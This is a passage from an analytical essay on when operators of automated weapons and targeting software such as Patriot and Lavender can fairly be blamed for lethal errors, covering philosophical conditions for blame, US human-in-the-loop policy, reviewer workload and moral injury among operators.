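Some operators can do little more than approve or refuse. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available. In the first nine emergencies, people with one option made better decisions than the others because the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash.

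The participants with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than the rest did, but they did not hold the developer any more responsible. All participants could also reject every option, and did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Refusing would not have saved the drone, so the low rate doesn't show that they had stopped thinking.

### What a real console adds

In the aircraft and drone-war experiments, the machine was wrong about half the time. A weapon that failed so often would never enter service, so real operators meet errors much less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people accepted more wrong advice from consistently accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varied. A crew that has watched a system work correctly for months may therefore make more errors than the cadets did.

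But real crews know their equipment far better than someone who has had five practice rounds, and they can ask colleagues. One Patriot battery in 2003 checked the flight data and held its fire despite an order to launch. There is little experimental evidence about such crews. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) recruited officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but it measured what made them trust AI in strategic decisions, not whether they noticed its mistakes. A more useful test would put serving crews through long simulator shifts with a system that was nearly always right, and count how many of its errors they caught.

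## When it is fair to blame an operator

Experiments can show whom people blame for a machine's mistake, but not whether that blame is fair. Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone. The person must have been able to act otherwise in a way that mattered (the control condition), and must have known, or reasonably should have known, the facts that made the act wrong (the knowledge condition). Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who held that people act involuntarily when something forces them or when they act out of ignorance.

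Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) point out in *The Truth about Tracing* that each condition has a matching everyday excuse. Someone with an irresistible compulsion to steal can say "I couldn't help it". A guest who gives away a surprise party because nobody told him it was a surprise can say that he didn't know and couldn't have been expected to.

### Capacity and fair opportunity

Philosophers disagree about how much control a person needs to be blamed. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) describe a modest kind called guidance control. Roughly, a person has it if the action comes from their own way of making decisions and that way of deciding responds to reasons. A crew drilled to fire at every missile symbol, whatever else the screen showed, would have very little of it. The crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have held fire if a friendly IFF reply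 had arrived, so they had guidance control, and their excuse has to rest mainly on what they could not know.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart developed a stricter test for negligence, where a person causes harm without noticing the risk. Greenberg, in *'But What Does that Say About Me?'*, quotes Hart's rule that the law should punish only people who had "the normal capacities, physical and mental" to obey it and a fair opportunity to use them. The mental capacities include remembering, thinking before acting and telling a dangerous situation from a harmless one, so "I didn't think" does not excuse someone who could have thought. Fair opportunity matters more for weapon crews, because armed forces select people with normal capacities and then sometimes give them no chance to use them.

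Greenberg objects that failing to use a capacity is not enough to make someone blameworthy. The failure must also reflect badly on the person by showing ill will or too little concern for others. Vasquez in the Uber car and Mitchell at the McCain's throttles could both have looked in the right place. But streaming a video while responsible for a moving car reflects much worse on a person than overlooking a small box on a screen after too little sleep.

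### Questions for a weapon that leaves little time

In *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) examine responsibility in teams of people and machines. They consider whether the person knew the facts, had a suitable alternative and was free to choose it. For an operator with seconds to decide, this means asking five questions.

1. Was there time to check? The relevant time runs from when the operator saw the track to the last moment for a decision, and it has to be longer than the check takes. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, notes that training can speed up habits but not careful reasoning. An operator with ten seconds will mostly do what he has practised.
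2. Was there a second source of information? It has to be independent of the first, or its agreement means little.
3. Was refusal allowed and practicable? The rules may let a crew hold fire while their training teaches them not to, and holding fire may put their own lives at risk.
4. Did the operator know how the classifier fails? Everybody knows that computers make mistakes. What an operator needs to know is more specific, such as that a landing jet with a dead transponder can look like a missile.
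5. If the operator did not know, was that ignorance his own fault? Skipping a lesson is different from never being offered one.

Philosophers argue most about culpable ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes the strictest view, that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they knowingly did something wrong that led to their ignorance. People seldom skip a briefing while thinking that this is wrong and might get someone killed, so on this view hardly anyone would be to blame. Other philosophers think people are to blame if they should and could have known better.

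The encyclopedia illustrates this with a mother who leaves her dog in a hot car for what should be a few minutes. A crisis at her children's school keeps her for hours, and she forgets the dog. She meant no harm, but she still seems blameworthy. The Patriot tactical director near Karbala, who may have forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, is in a similar position.

It is hard to show that someone who forgot could have remembered. If the mother would forget the dog in nearly every crisis of this kind, it makes little sense to say that she was able to remember it. For weapon crews, running the substitution test in a simulator could give some evidence, although it measures what colleagues can do rather than what this person could have done.

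### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A person who lacks control at the moment of a harm may still be responsible for it. In Fischer and Tognazzini's example, a man gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow for him to stop in time. He is responsible because he could have stayed sober and should have known what drinking might lead to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this derivative responsibility, and looking for the earlier choice is called tracing. Aristotle also knew the idea and mentioned laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk.

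Tracing works only if the person met both conditions at the earlier time. An operator who skips a required equipment check may be unable to recognise a friendly aircraft an hour later, but he could have done the check, and he knew what it was for. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such a choice a "benighting act", because it leaves the person without knowledge he later needs.

Manuel Vargas, another philosopher, asked how precisely the person must have foreseen the harm. In his example, Jeff makes himself rude at 15 to impress girls and decades later lays off employees with great cruelty. No teenager could have foreseen those layoffs. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff did not need to foresee them, because he could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly.

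Their answer suits weapons well. An officer who fails to report a broken IFF can be blamed without foreseeing which jet will be hit, or when. But the description of the harm can also be too general. Anyone who works on a missile system can foresee that something might go wrong some day, and blaming them all on that basis would be absurd. A sensible middle course is to require that the person could foresee the kind of harm the neglected precaution was meant to prevent. For an IFF check, that means shooting down a friendly aircraft.

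Tracing follows one person back through his own choices and does not move blame to anyone else. But looking for an operator's earlier choice often reveals choices that other people made. If he never learned how the classifier fails, for example, somebody decided what his training course would cover. Investigators then have to apply both conditions separately to the trainers, commanders and designers.

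People who made decisions before deployment often have weaker excuses than the operator, because they had months to think. In a 2013 case against the Ministry of Defence, quoted in Devitt (2022), the UK Supreme Court thought it easier to find negligence in these earlier decisions about training or equipment, when there was time to assess the risks. The more those decisions or the enemy constrain someone in the field, the harder it is to find that person at fault.

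However, people who had time to think may still have lacked the information they needed. An engineer who set Patriot's criteria for recognizing missiles from all over the world may not have known that the Army would station a battery near a busy approach route without a data link. The people who sent the battery there knew the location but may not have known the criteria. If nobody knew both, the fault lies with whoever should have made sure that someone did.

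Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" to make such choices easier to trace. Before deploying an autonomous weapon, commanders and experts would set out what it may do, much as patients sign directives for medical care that they may later be unable to discuss. Patriot was not fully autonomous, but a similar record would have shown who had accepted its criteria for use in airspace full of friendly jets, which both Tornado inquiries left unresolved.

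### The Tornado crew and Gettysburg's captain

The soldiers who shot down the Tornado and the captain of Gettysburg both believed they were firing at a missile. In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, Hart lists a mistake about what one's action affects among the conditions that can excuse a person from punishment. How far the mistake excuses the soldiers or the captain depends on how they came to make it.

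| Question | Patriot crew | Gettysburg's captain |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check? | A minute at most | Little that night, but weeks to deal with the faulty IFF |
| Second source? | Only a radio link through another battery | The carrier, other ships and the group's staff |
| Refusal practicable? | Permitted, but against their training and possibly fatal | Permitted, but possibly fatal |
| Knew how identification fails? | Apparently not | His watchstanders knew that the IFF often failed |
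| Ignorance their own fault? | Mostly not | To the extent that he was ignorant, largely yes |

The missing Mode 1 codes are the best case for placing some blame on the Patriot crew. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause only if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. Even if the soldiers could have obtained the codes and did not bother, their carelessness would probably not have caused the deaths by this definition, because a transponder without power would not have answered in Mode 1 anyway.

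The crew could also have held fire, but they had no particular reason to doubt the symbol on the screen. Some philosophers hold that a person can be blamed only if he believed he had an acceptable alternative. The crew thought a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would hardly have seemed acceptable, and they deserve little or no blame.

If we judged only the last minute, the captain would not look very different, although he had more sources to consult. The stronger case against him comes from tracing, because he had weeks to prepare his crew for the faulty IFF, and shooting down a friendly jet was the kind of harm to expect from it.

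His superiors' decisions had left him with less control than his rank suggests, but he still had authority over how his crew prepared. The two soldiers in the Patriot cabin had no such authority over their training or communications, which is the main reason the answers about blame differ.

### The soldier's share

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman argues that a soldier's responsibility is narrow but real. He is responding to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who claimed that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Schieman replies that soldiers never kill purely for their own ends, so they have always shared responsibility with the commanders who direct them. The soldier must consider whether a particular target is lawful and the attack proportionate, while the commander must consider the wider purpose of the violence and whether the soldiers and weapons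 are fit for the task.

One of Schieman's examples is Captor, a retired US Navy mine that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. The Navy claimed Captor could distinguish Soviet submarines from other traffic by sound. Any such system makes some mistakes, so the commander's duty included placing the mines where a mistake was unlikely to kill civilians. By the same standard, the commanders who put an isolated Patriot battery near a return route bear a good deal of responsibility for the downing of the Tornado. Schieman still names operators, together with commanders, as the people most directly responsible for advanced weapons, and he says rather little about designers.

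Schieman's most useful point is that blaming one person more does not require blaming another less. He describes Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape of a 14-year-old girl and murdered her and her family. Green had repeatedly told a combat stress team that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and the Army left him on duty. Schieman argues that Green's blame and his superiors' blame are more or less independent. His superiors would have been negligent even if Green had killed nobody, and their negligence does not make Green any less guilty.

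This is a serious objection to much talk of moral crumple zones, which can suggest that blaming designers more means blaming operators less. Participants in one of the experiments by Meier and colleagues treated blame that way. But blame works more like punishment than compensation. Walker-Munro and Assaad quote a British judgment about three people who break into a house at the urging of a fourth. Each of the four receives a separate punishment, but they are jointly liable for the owner's single loss.

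The objection is right, so other people's mistakes, however many, cannot clear the crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew are cleared because they had no good way to discover the computer's error. The broad criteria count against whoever accepted them and help explain why the crew were deceived, but no blame moves from the crew to those who accepted the criteria. A crumple zone is therefore better understood as an operator who receives more blame than their own control and knowledge justify, regardless of how much anyone else receives.

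### Bad, mad and "cooked"

Devitt sorts the people armed forces blame for civilian deaths into three kinds. The first two come from Neta Crawford, who observed that militaries tend to blame individuals for such deaths rather than their own procedures. "Bad apples" kill civilians deliberately, and "mad apples" can no longer make sound decisions. Devitt adds "cooked" apples, good people whom an organization puts in a position where they can hardly decide well, and who then take the blame or blame themselves. The Tornado crew fit this description, at least with regard to the position they were in.

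Devitt's three kinds of apple leave out operators who are simply careless. Moncrief, who decided against the first warning to the Iraqi jet on the Stark, fits none of them, because he was neither malicious nor mad and the Navy had given him orders and equipment he could have used. Devitt's conditions for blame do cover him, because they include negligence.

She also applies the label too broadly. She calls Vasquez "cooked" because human attention wanders when a machine does nearly all the work, and blames Uber for ignoring decades of research on this. That is a good criticism of Uber, but she concedes that Vasquez could have avoided the crash by watching the road, and looking at a phone is a choice in a way that a wandering mind is not. Her military example is the 2015 American air attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. She says that nobody at higher levels took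 responsibility for the systems behind it, but the book she cites lists a general among the 12 people the military punished.

Her practical suggestion is better than her categories. Before a system enters service, researchers would go through operators' decisions with them and ask at which points they felt free, capable and responsible. Operators can misjudge this, so feeling powerless does not prove that they were. But if every crew in a trial reported that they could do nothing except press the button, the armed force would know before anyone died that it was about to make them take the blame for failures they could not prevent.

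### Answering, blame and punishment

Soldiers accept a duty to answer for what their weapons do, but this duty is different from blame, and both are different from liability to punishment. This is a reply to the view that, because soldiers accept the duty, it is too lenient to ask what they controlled and knew before blaming them. Greenberg takes the distinction from two legal philosophers. Antony Duff describes responsibility as an obligation to answer for one's conduct, and Joseph Raz points out that someone with a good excuse can be responsible in this sense without being to blame.

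An operator can have a duty to explain an outcome that was not his fault, and accepting a dangerous job may commit him to explaining every outcome. The Patriot soldiers owed investigators a full explanation simply because they had fired and two men had died. But it would be fair to blame them only if they had control and knowledge, and punishing them in court would also require proof of an offence.

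A role can also demand too much. Porter and colleagues suggest that each duty in a role should be clear, achievable with the support available and compatible with the person's other duties. If the Army expects an operator to fire within seconds and also to catch the computer's rare mistakes, those duties conflict, and one of them may be impossible to fulfil.

Schieman is stricter about commanders. He answers "so much the worse for fairness" to the complaint that it is unfair to blame them for what autonomous weapons do. But the law he cites is fairer than this suggests, because it has both a knowledge condition and a control condition. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, superiors share responsibility for a subordinate's crime if they knew about it, or had information from which they should have known, and failed to take all feasible measures within their power to stop it. The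 rule covers war crimes, not honest mistakes, but it would be odd to judge an honest mistake more harshly.

The last objection is that operators who expect to be excused will take less care. Hart took this kind of argument seriously. Jeremy Bentham claimed that punishing innocent people is pointless because the threat of punishment cannot deter them. Hart replied that punishing them might still deter others, as Gardner (2008) explains in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*. Punishing a blameless Patriot crew might therefore make other crews more careful.

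Hart thought that punishing an innocent person would usually be wrong even if it improved safety. Nayfeld, in *Criminal Responsibility*, finds that Hart's rule about capacity and fair opportunity rests on liberty and justice, not usefulness. Hart accepted that an extreme case might justify such a punishment, but he insisted that the gain in safety would not simply cancel out what was sacrificed.

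Punishing crews for mistaken shots is also unlikely to prevent many errors overall. A crew who fear prison for shooting down a friendly jet will probably wait longer before firing, which makes them more likely to fail to stop a real attack. Operators can reduce both kinds of error mostly through work they do before the last minute, such as testing equipment, reporting faults and briefing the next watch. They control these tasks and know why they matter, so an armed force can fairly punish operators who neglect them. Anyone who knew about the IFF fault on Gettysburg and went off watch without mentioning it would have deserved a reprimand even if both missiles had missed.

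## Whether human-in-the-loop rules produce accountability or scapegoats

Governments usually respond to worries about automated weapons by promising that a person will remain in charge of decisions to use force. This promise can produce accountability if that person has the control and knowledge that fair blame requires. Otherwise, it mainly determines in advance who will be blamed. The most important American rule is loose enough to allow either outcome.

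### What the rules require

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012, and its latest published revision is from January 2023. It requires designers to let a weapon's commanders and crew exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Even officers who work on such weapons have misread this as a requirement for a human in the loop. In 2021 a colonel responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that the policy required a person to authorize the engagement at some point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called him "simply wrong".

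The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" human judgement a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. Human judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then selects its own targets. A commander who puts a Patriot battery in automatic mode might therefore comply even though nobody approves each shot.

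The directive also requires displays that trained operators can easily understand and training that covers a system's limitations in realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review for an urgent need. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, such as the Phalanx gun on Stark, are exempt from this review.

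The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover targeting software. Maven, for example, recommended the school at Minab as a target but does not fire weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets should count as part of a weapon system. A House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

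In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and also told it to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and wanted an answer by 26 June (Gallego, 2026). In early September, as the deadline approached, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, was still urging the Pentagon to build human control into the weapons themselves. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording is apparently still in force. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but it does not have to tell the public.

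The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) complained that the key phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. An amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would address the second complaint by writing the 2023 policy into law. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that the amendment is intended to require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved it in June, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described its passage through the full Congress as uncertain.

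NATO's principles, which The Cove quotes, include both "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility", which are separate requirements. A legislature can assign responsibility by law, but it cannot enable someone to exercise judgement when they have ten seconds and one symbol to look at.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014 but have not agreed on a common standard. Many want a rule based on "meaningful human control". On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and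 Russia has also resisted binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so either country could block a treaty under it.

### The case for a named approver

The simplest argument for requiring a person's approval is that people will take more care over a strike if they have to put their names to it. This works only for things the person can check or change, as with a ship's captain, but someone with an hour and a telephone can check a lot.

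An approver can also refuse, and a rule that removed people from the decision would remove that possibility. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a computerized warning system reported American missiles. He judged the alarm false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. In 2003, the Patriot officers who checked the flight data also decided not to fire.

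The third argument is that victims and courts need someone to question. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan. His snipers and machine-gun team reported enemy movement, radio intercepts seemed to confirm it, and he authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes that he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He thinks software that compared the sensor feeds might have flagged a contradiction that day, but he wants software to inform such decisions and a person to make them. He believes close combat depends on reading people's intentions, which software cannot do.

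Ramos's story is better evidence for human accountability than for human accuracy. He had experienced soldiers, air support and several sources that agreed, and he still got it wrong. But his commander learned at once who had decided and could ask him why. Ramos also had the authority to wait, so he could meaningfully accept responsibility. A Patriot operator could have accepted responsibility in the same words after the Tornado was lost, but they would have been much less accurate.

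Questioning the approver also requires knowing who it was. The Navy has kept secret whom it punished over Gettysburg. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not have enough detail to know whether a person always approved strikes on Iran, and that he was not looking for that detail. If the legislators who oversee the Pentagon do not know whether there was an approver, a victim's family has little chance of questioning one.

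### How control becomes a formality

Bode and Watts argue that armed forces have been reducing human control for decades without openly deciding to. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied in detail those involved in four sets of failures: Iran Air Flight 655, Flight 752, the Patriot shootdowns and the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. They call human control "meaningless" in two senses. In a single engagement, the system is too fast and complex for the operator to deliberate. Over the years, each task handed to the machine has left the operator with less to decide. Operators end up in "minimal but impossibly complex roles", with little to do until they have to catch a mistake the machine has missed.

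Bode and Watts think the way crews operate air defence systems has set an unspoken standard. At least 89 armed forces use these systems, and what their crews do every day has come to look normal. That matters for a rule whose key word is "appropriate", because officials who judge what is appropriate by what is usual will accept two soldiers in a cabin with seconds to veto a computer's classification.

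The cases are a selective sample because they all involve systems that had failed. Crews who overruled a machine are harder to find in the records. The cases also differ. The Vincennes's computer had the airliner's altitude right, and Iran's operator apparently classified Flight 752 as a threat himself. Patriot is the better example of human control that had become a formality, though even there some officers managed to refuse.

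Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) found a similar problem in civilian government. It examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of software used for official decisions, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. The policies can therefore do harm. An agency can get to use a tool known to make serious mistakes by reassuring critics that an official will review its output. When the official fails to catch an error, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

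A flawed tool may still do better than people working alone, so adopting it could be right. Green objects that the promise of oversight lets an agency adopt a tool without showing that it does better. He wants agencies to justify using the tool at all, to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both to public review before adoption. Patriot's developers, who never tested whether crews could catch its errors, would have failed the second requirement. Public review is harder for a weapon whose workings are secret. The Pentagon's senior review is the nearest equivalent, but the reviewers belong to the department that wants the weapon.

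Part of the trouble is that people disagree about what the human is for. *Humans in the Loop*, by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), distinguishes nine purposes. A person may be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, bear liability, slow the process down, or link the system with its users. A person may also serve as a token that somebody is watching, or be there only to preserve a job.

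These purposes call for different arrangements, and some conflict. An operator needs time and information to correct errors, but only has to be identifiable and hold a rank to bear liability. An operator meant to slow the process down gets in the way of a commander who bought the system to speed it up. An operator who must take over in an emergency needs regular practice at the manual task, which automation takes away. An armed force that puts a person in the loop without choosing among these purposes may tell the public that the operator corrects errors, but not give the operator the time or information to do so.

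Crootof and her colleagues also warn that pairing a person with a machine may combine the weaknesses of both rather than their strengths, as when a tired operator trusts a classifier that is wrong.

### Lavender

Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, describes human approval as a formality in the Israeli army's war in Gaza. It drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender was an AI system that rated how likely Palestinians in Gaza were to be militants, and that it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. After checking several hundred of its choices by hand and finding about 90 percent of them correct, the army gave officers broad permission to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

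One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and served only as a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man, since a woman would indicate a mistake. If the 10 percent error rate applied to all 37,000 people the system marked, it marked about 3,700 wrongly. It is unknown how many of them the army attacked.

The army denied the central claim, saying that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

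The army and the officers contradict each other on what Lavender is, and the officers' anonymity makes their account hard to test. They contradict each other less on the checking, because the army described what its orders require and the officers described what they did. This gap could be another case of what Snook called practical drift, though drift usually happens without permission from above. If the officers are right that the army authorized them to accept the lists, the commanders who did so made the important decision, and each officer's approval added almost nothing.

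The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target also said he handled dozens a day. At that speed, the work takes well under an hour, so lack of time cannot fully explain his haste. He could have looked at each target for longer, but apparently nobody expected him to.

### How many targets a person can check

Elsewhere, the number of targets alone may make approval a formality. The time available for each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by their working minutes, divided by the number of targets. As a hypothetical example, suppose that ten reviewers each spend eight hours a day checking targets, and that a proper check takes half an hour. Together they have 4,800 minutes a day, enough for 160 proper checks.

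| Targets a day | Minutes per target with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed for a 30-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96 | 4 |
| 160 | 30 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 63 |

Suppose also that one recommended target in 100 is wrong, that a half-hour check catches nine out of ten wrong targets, and that a five-minute check catches two out of ten. At 160 targets a day, the ten reviewers will approve a wrong target about once every six days. At 1,000 a day, they will approve eight wrong targets daily, nearly one each.

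An investigator who looks at any one of those eight mistakes will find a reviewer's name and probably a clue that the reviewer missed. That finding may be correct, but replacing the reviewer would change nothing, because the next one would also have five minutes. Which reviewer faces an inquiry will depend largely on which mistake becomes public.

The calculation best fits targets that software proposes during a campaign, since reviewers can start on long-listed buildings well in advance.

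Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, because AI also shortens the time in which a person can intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern went beyond weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The hearing was probably the one described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose witnesses came from Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and research institutes. If so, the panel leaned towards critics of military AI, but their argument about the time to intervene does not depend on their politics.

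### Making the approver's role real

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control. The operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it goes wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinize the system's output. They add that operators must be able to stop an attack, and that even stringent training will not solve everything. The cases suggest further conditions, most of which an armed force could test before relying on anyone's approval.

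| Condition | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| Enough time | Measure how long a proper check takes and compare it with the time available |
| Independent information | Trace each source back, to make sure that it does not draw on the same radar or database as the recommendation |
| Authority to refuse without penalty | Count refusals and see what happened to the careers of those who refused |
| Training in how the system fails | Plant errors in exercises and record how many the crews catch |
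| A cap on volume | Set a daily limit from the number of reviewers, and stop when they reach it |
| Responsibility assigned in advance | Have named designers and commanders sign for the criteria, the location and the pace |

Planting errors is perhaps the most useful of these tests. Airport security services already insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. If a targeting staff caught only two of ten schools planted among its proposed targets, its commander would know before a real strike that the staff's approval was a poor safeguard against error.

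It is easy to mistake a system's check of its own intelligence for independent information. Keating reports that after Minab, Palantir upgraded Maven to re-examine its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This may well prevent some errors, but it does not give the reviewer a second source. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see the sources.

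Assigning responsibility in advance would correct an imbalance in the present rules. The Department of Defense summarizes the 2023 directive as imposing a duty of care on those who authorize, direct or operate a weapon. The matching requirement for reliability describes the weapon without assigning anyone a duty. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa who studies military ethics, told Small Wars Journal that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions "ultimately drive outcomes". If a developer signed the classification criteria, a court could question that developer as well as the operator. The operator should keep their existing duties, since an operator who ignored a clear warning would still be at fault.

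Armed forces can raise the serious objection that these conditions cancel the speed for which they bought the system. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that the war against Iran had confirmed benefits including "decisive speed", and reported a fourfold increase in users. According to a New Yorker report cited by Small Wars Journal, Maven lets a person go from identifying a target to destroying it in four clicks. A half-hour check between the second and third clicks would lose some of that speed, and an enemy that skipped the check might strike first.

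The reply is correct for an incoming missile, because the ship has only a minute to respond and no rule can extend that to half an hour. Requiring a person to approve each shot would make the operator a moral crumple zone. It would be more honest to let the weapon fire by itself within set limits of place, time and type of target, and to hold the people who set those limits responsible for them. Operators would then answer for what they can control, such as testing the IFF and reporting faults. The directive's flexible wording permits this arrangement but does not ensure that anyone signs for the limits.

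The reply is weak when the target is a building that reviewers could have checked weeks earlier. Moving vehicles and individual people are harder cases, because they may be gone in half an hour and are easy to misidentify. But checking doesn't have to use up all the time that software saves. If preparing a target takes three hours by hand and five minutes with software (again, these figures are illustrative), the process with a 30-minute check added is still about five times as fast as doing it by hand.

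The 63 reviewers in the example would also cost far less than the weapons they were approving, although an armed force that has let its pool of targeting specialists shrink could not find them quickly. A commander might still decide not to wait for them. That may sometimes be defensible, but the commander is then choosing to accept more wrong strikes, and the record of each strike should name both the commander and the reviewer who had five minutes to review it.

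## Moral injury among operators

A reviewer who approves a wrong strike after five minutes, or a soldier who fires at a friendly jet, may suffer for it even if nobody punishes them. Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, failed to prevent or witnessed something that violates one's own moral beliefs, or from betrayal by those in authority. Operators whose automated weapons make lethal errors may experience both the violation and the betrayal. They have taken part in killings they did not intend, and the armed force that gave them the weapons may then blame them.

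### What the term covers

*Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025), an article by a US Navy officer, gives a two-part definition of moral injury drawn from the work of two clinicians. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated Vietnam veterans, described "a betrayal of what's right by someone who holds legitimate authority". The psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues focused on acts that violate a person's deep moral beliefs, whether the person committed them, failed to prevent them, saw them or learned of them later. The symptoms include shame, withdrawal from other people, loss of trust or faith, drug and alcohol abuse, and suicide.

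Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is mainly a disorder of fear. In Shay's view, people with PTSD keep the habits that made sense when others were trying to kill them, even after they are safe. Typical signs of PTSD are flashbacks, constant alertness and a strong startle response, while sorrow, shame and alienation are more typical of moral injury. The two overlap, and one event can cause both. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed for up to a minute that a missile was about to hit them, and then learned that they had killed two allies.

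Moral injury is not a psychiatric diagnosis. But in September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association widened a category in its diagnostic manual from "Religious or Spiritual Problem" to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem", according to Harvard University's *DSM recognizes moral injury, thanks to Human Flourishing Program research* (2025). The category covers problems that deserve a clinician's attention but are not mental disorders.

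Guilt is narrower than moral injury. It is the feeling of having done wrong, can be appropriate, and often fades after an apology or a punishment. Moral injury lasts and disrupts a person's life, and someone morally injured by his superiors' betrayal may feel anger but no guilt.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a third feeling, agent-regret, which is the distress of having caused harm without being at fault. His example is a truck driver who runs over a child. The driver feels something that a bystander does not, and we would think less of him if he shrugged the death off. Alexander quotes the philosopher David Sussman, who adds that other people should try to exonerate the driver, but that he should resist. Agent-regret is therefore neither an illness nor a mistake, though it could presumably turn into moral injury if it never eased.

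### Taking part and taking the blame

Anyone who kills by mistake can suffer moral injury, including a truck driver or a soldier with a rifle. Operators cleared by every inquiry, such as the soldiers who fired on the Tornado, can suffer it too.

Being wrongly blamed is a different injury, and a moral crumple zone creates the conditions for it. The undeserved blame often comes from the institution that trained the operator. If the Army had punished a Patriot crew for trusting the system, which it had taught them to do, the punishment would have fitted Shay's definition of betrayal almost exactly. Superiors can also betray soldiers when no machine is involved, as happened to Shay's patients. But an operator who is fairly punished for his own carelessness has not been betrayed, however ashamed he feels.

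The two injuries can also make each other worse. In Sussman's account, the driver blames himself and everyone else tells him that he should not. When an operator becomes a moral crumple zone, the people best placed to reassure him instead tell him that he is to blame, as he feared.

Devitt similarly distinguishes the operator in a crumple zone from the "extreme moral witness", who gets to know a target's humanity so well that harming the person violates his own beliefs. She sets out separate conditions for when an operator deserves blame. Her argument is conceptual, and she does not measure how often either situation occurs.

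### Studies of drone crews

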